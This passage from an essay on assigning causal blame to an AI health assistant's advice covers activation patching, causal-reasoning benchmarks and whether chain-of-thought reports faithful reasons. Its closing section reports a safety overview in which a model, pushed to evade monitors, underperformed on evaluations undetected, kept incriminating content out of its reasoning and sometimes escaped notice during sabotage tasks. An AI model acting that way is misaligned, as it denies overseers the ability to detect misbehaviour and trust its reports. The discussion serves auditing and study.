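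Language models can also act as simulators, predicting how a described world will change after each action. *From Word to World* (2025) reports strong evidence that they can do this in text-based environments, but finds that their reliability depends on the environment's complexity and on how well the training data cover the relevant behaviour. This bears directly on the third view, because such a simulator predicts the effects of actions. Its errors would tend to be worst where few people had tried the action and recorded the result.

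According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), any world model an agent has is usually spread across its prompts, the language model's weights, stored documents, tools and the code that controls them. A researcher who examined only the language model would miss parts of it.

To extract a graph that runs from the chest-pain assistant's advice to harm, a researcher would have to establish several things:

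- Some activations represent the severity of the illness, the advice, what the user does and whether harm follows, and the assistant uses them to predict what happens to the user.
- When the represented illness is severe, swapping the represented advice from "rest" to "go" lowers the predicted risk of harm from 50% to 20%.
- When the severity is unknown, the same swap leaves the represented chance of a severe illness at 20%. In an assistant that mistakes its own advice for a doctor's, that chance would jump from 5.3% to 66.7%.
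- The edit changes the whole predicted course of events and not just the next word. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* sets a requirement of this kind, and compares each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit of the wrong target.
- The predictions match what happens to real users.

Patching shows what the assistant would predict after different advice, but it can't show whether that prediction is correct, because a wrong belief responds to a patch as clearly as a right one. Checking the prediction requires evidence from outside the network. Nobody appears to have carried out the whole procedure, including this check, on an assistant that people use.

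### Asking systems causal questions

A much easier test is to ask a system questions whose answers follow from a known causal graph. Many later tests have been modeled on CLadder, a set of such questions from 2023. A 2025 tutorial from MPI-SWS, a German research institute, gives a typical question. The rainy season brings rain and keeps the sprinkler off, and either rain or the sprinkler makes the ground wet. Would the ground be wet if it were the dry season instead? It would, because the sprinkler would then be on.

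Newer tests cover more of what attribution requires. *METER* (2026) contains 4,145 samples, each with questions at three levels about a single passage: which causal relations it describes, what a new event would change, and what would have happened if an earlier event had been different. Because the passage stays the same, the results show at which level a system starts to fail. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) presents short stories, each with a causal claim that the system must accept or reject. Its counterfactual questions include but-for tests and cases like the pharmacy's tablets, where one cause overtakes another. A system that tends to agree will do badly on the invalid claims, and one that tends to doubt will do badly on the valid ones. In the chest-pain case, a system that tends to agree might blame itself when the family asks and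 clear itself when the developer does.

A correct answer may come from memory, because any language model has been trained on text saying that people with heart attacks should go to hospital. It can therefore identify "rest" as the more dangerous advice without using the developer's table. Testers can prevent this by replacing the real terms with invented words. A system that is told only how often "zorp" and "blick" followed "fenning" has to work out the answer by adjusting for severity. A harder test swaps the labels, so that the figures make hospital the dangerous choice. A system that relies on memory will then still recommend hospital instead of identifying the danger from the figures.

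*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight open models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 80 CLadder questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as one that stipulates a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models gave the answer that the question supported only 35% to 52.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The problem affected the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, as well as the one with half a billion. But a probe trained on questions that agree with common sense, then applied unchanged to these, found the supported answer in the models' activations at least 96.9% of the time. A control probe trained on shuffled answers scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower.

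So a model can represent the right answer internally and still give the wrong one. Ding and Zhang add that other researchers have found the same gap in medical triage, which is the chest-pain assistant's job. An investigator who only asks the assistant questions could underestimate what it has learned.

Their evidence that the models use this internal answer is more mixed. In one 7-billion-parameter model, they removed the direction in the activations that separates a question from its reversed version. This shrank the difference between the model's responses to the two by 96%, compared with 32% when they removed a comparable direction found from nonsense questions. However, moving the activations along the first direction changed the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Copying the entire set of activations from a matching common-sense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers, but they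 did this at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, so it may largely have transferred the other question's answer.

The finding is also limited to causal claims stated in the question. If a question says that smoking prevents lung cancer, a probe that finds this claim in the activations shows that the model has encoded what the question said, not that it believes the claim or can infer anything new from it.

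*Caliper* (2026) tests whether answers on CLadder and two similar sets depend on particular words or on the causal structure. It describes its results as a limitation of asking a question once with no examples, and makes no claim about how well models could do with further training or better prompts. The same caution seems right for this whole group of tests. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that training data contain only what happened and so teach a model only the factual part of the possible outcomes, which is one reason to expect trouble with counterfactuals. The argument is weaker for training text that reports experiments or works through counterfactuals, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte's did.

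### Judgements of actual cause

Most of these tests concern causes in general or what would follow from a stated change. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) introduces HCR-Bench, a set of 1,093 short stories for testing judgments about whether a particular event caused a particular outcome. In one, Janet is responsible for oiling a factory's machines and forgets. Kate, who works in human resources and has no such duty, notices and does nothing, and a machine breaks down. The question is whether Kate's inaction caused the breakdown, and the benchmark's answer is yes.

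That answer comes from what most people said in psychological experiments. Only 133 original stories with such answers remained after cleaning. The researchers added 30 by changing which event the question was about, and another 930 by having GPT-4o rewrite the stories in new settings.

| System | Correct unaided | Correct with the added procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
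| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0% | 67.2% |

Answering "yes" to everything would score 53.8%. Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged 65.75%. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, scored lowest without help. All of the models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so the systems of late 2026 may score higher.

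In the added procedure, the language model lists the events and judges whether each was an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, whether it was necessary or sufficient, whether it broke a norm and whether someone intended it. A fixed set of rules then combines these judgements into a yes or no. The improvement is real, but part of it comes from how the test was made. The researchers used the same rules to check the rewritten stories, and all of the stories passed, so a system that made every preliminary judgement correctly would get a perfect score on them.

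GPT-4's improvement may also have come from a shortcut. A statistical analysis suggested that its success depended heavily on whether an event was necessary and little on whether it was an actual cause. An event can be an actual cause without being necessary, which is why the but-for test fails in cases such as the two messages to the user and the daughter.

The benchmark counts the majority's answer as correct, which is a bigger problem for attribution than the scores. A system that matched the majority on every story would also have learned people's habits of judgement, perhaps including their sensitivity to how a story describes the software, which Carro and Lagnado found. It would be useful for predicting what a jury will say, but a court that already has a jury doesn't need a system that reproduces the same kind of judgement.

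### Whether a system can report its own reasons

An investigator might also ask the assistant why it told the user to rest. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing. The reasoning is faithful if it mentions what led to the answer.

Rerunning a model with part of its input removed can test whether its written reasoning reports what drove its advice. Suppose deleting a note about panic attacks cuts the share of "rest" replies to a severe message from 20% to 5%. The note then accounts for about three-quarters of those replies. If the written reasoning mentions the note in only one "rest" reply in ten, it usually omits the main cause of the advice. Ding and Zhang cite experiments from 2023 in which a model's explanation was a poor guide to the computation behind its answer.

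Introspection experiments test a harder ability, reporting on the network's internal state. A researcher can add a pattern that represents some idea, such as loudness, to the model's activations and ask whether it notices anything unusual. The researcher knows the right answer because they planted the idea. Models sometimes name it but often miss it. A fair test also compares the model with a second model that sees only the transcript. If the second model guesses the answer equally well, the first may be inferring its own state from outside evidence.

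Written reasoning may be getting less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an overseer is less able to detect misbehaviour from what the model does and writes. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice while carrying out sabotage tasks.

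OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that the model hides coded reasoning in innocent text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. So the results don't show that Astra conceals its reasons in ordinary use. But they do mean that an investigator can't treat the absence of a damning reason from the chain of thought as evidence that the model had none. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

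A chain of thought can still be important evidence in a dispute. If the assistant had written "this could be a heart attack, but the user seems frightened of hospitals" before advising rest, the family would have evidence that it represented the danger. Beckers's condition for moral responsibility depends on such evidence, and a claim that the developer's monitors should have caught the reply might depend on it too.

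The sentence would not show that the advice caused the harm. If the assistant could report its reasons perfectly and a patching experiment confirmed every one, the investigator would know why it said "rest", but the probability of necessity would still lie between 0.6 and 1.
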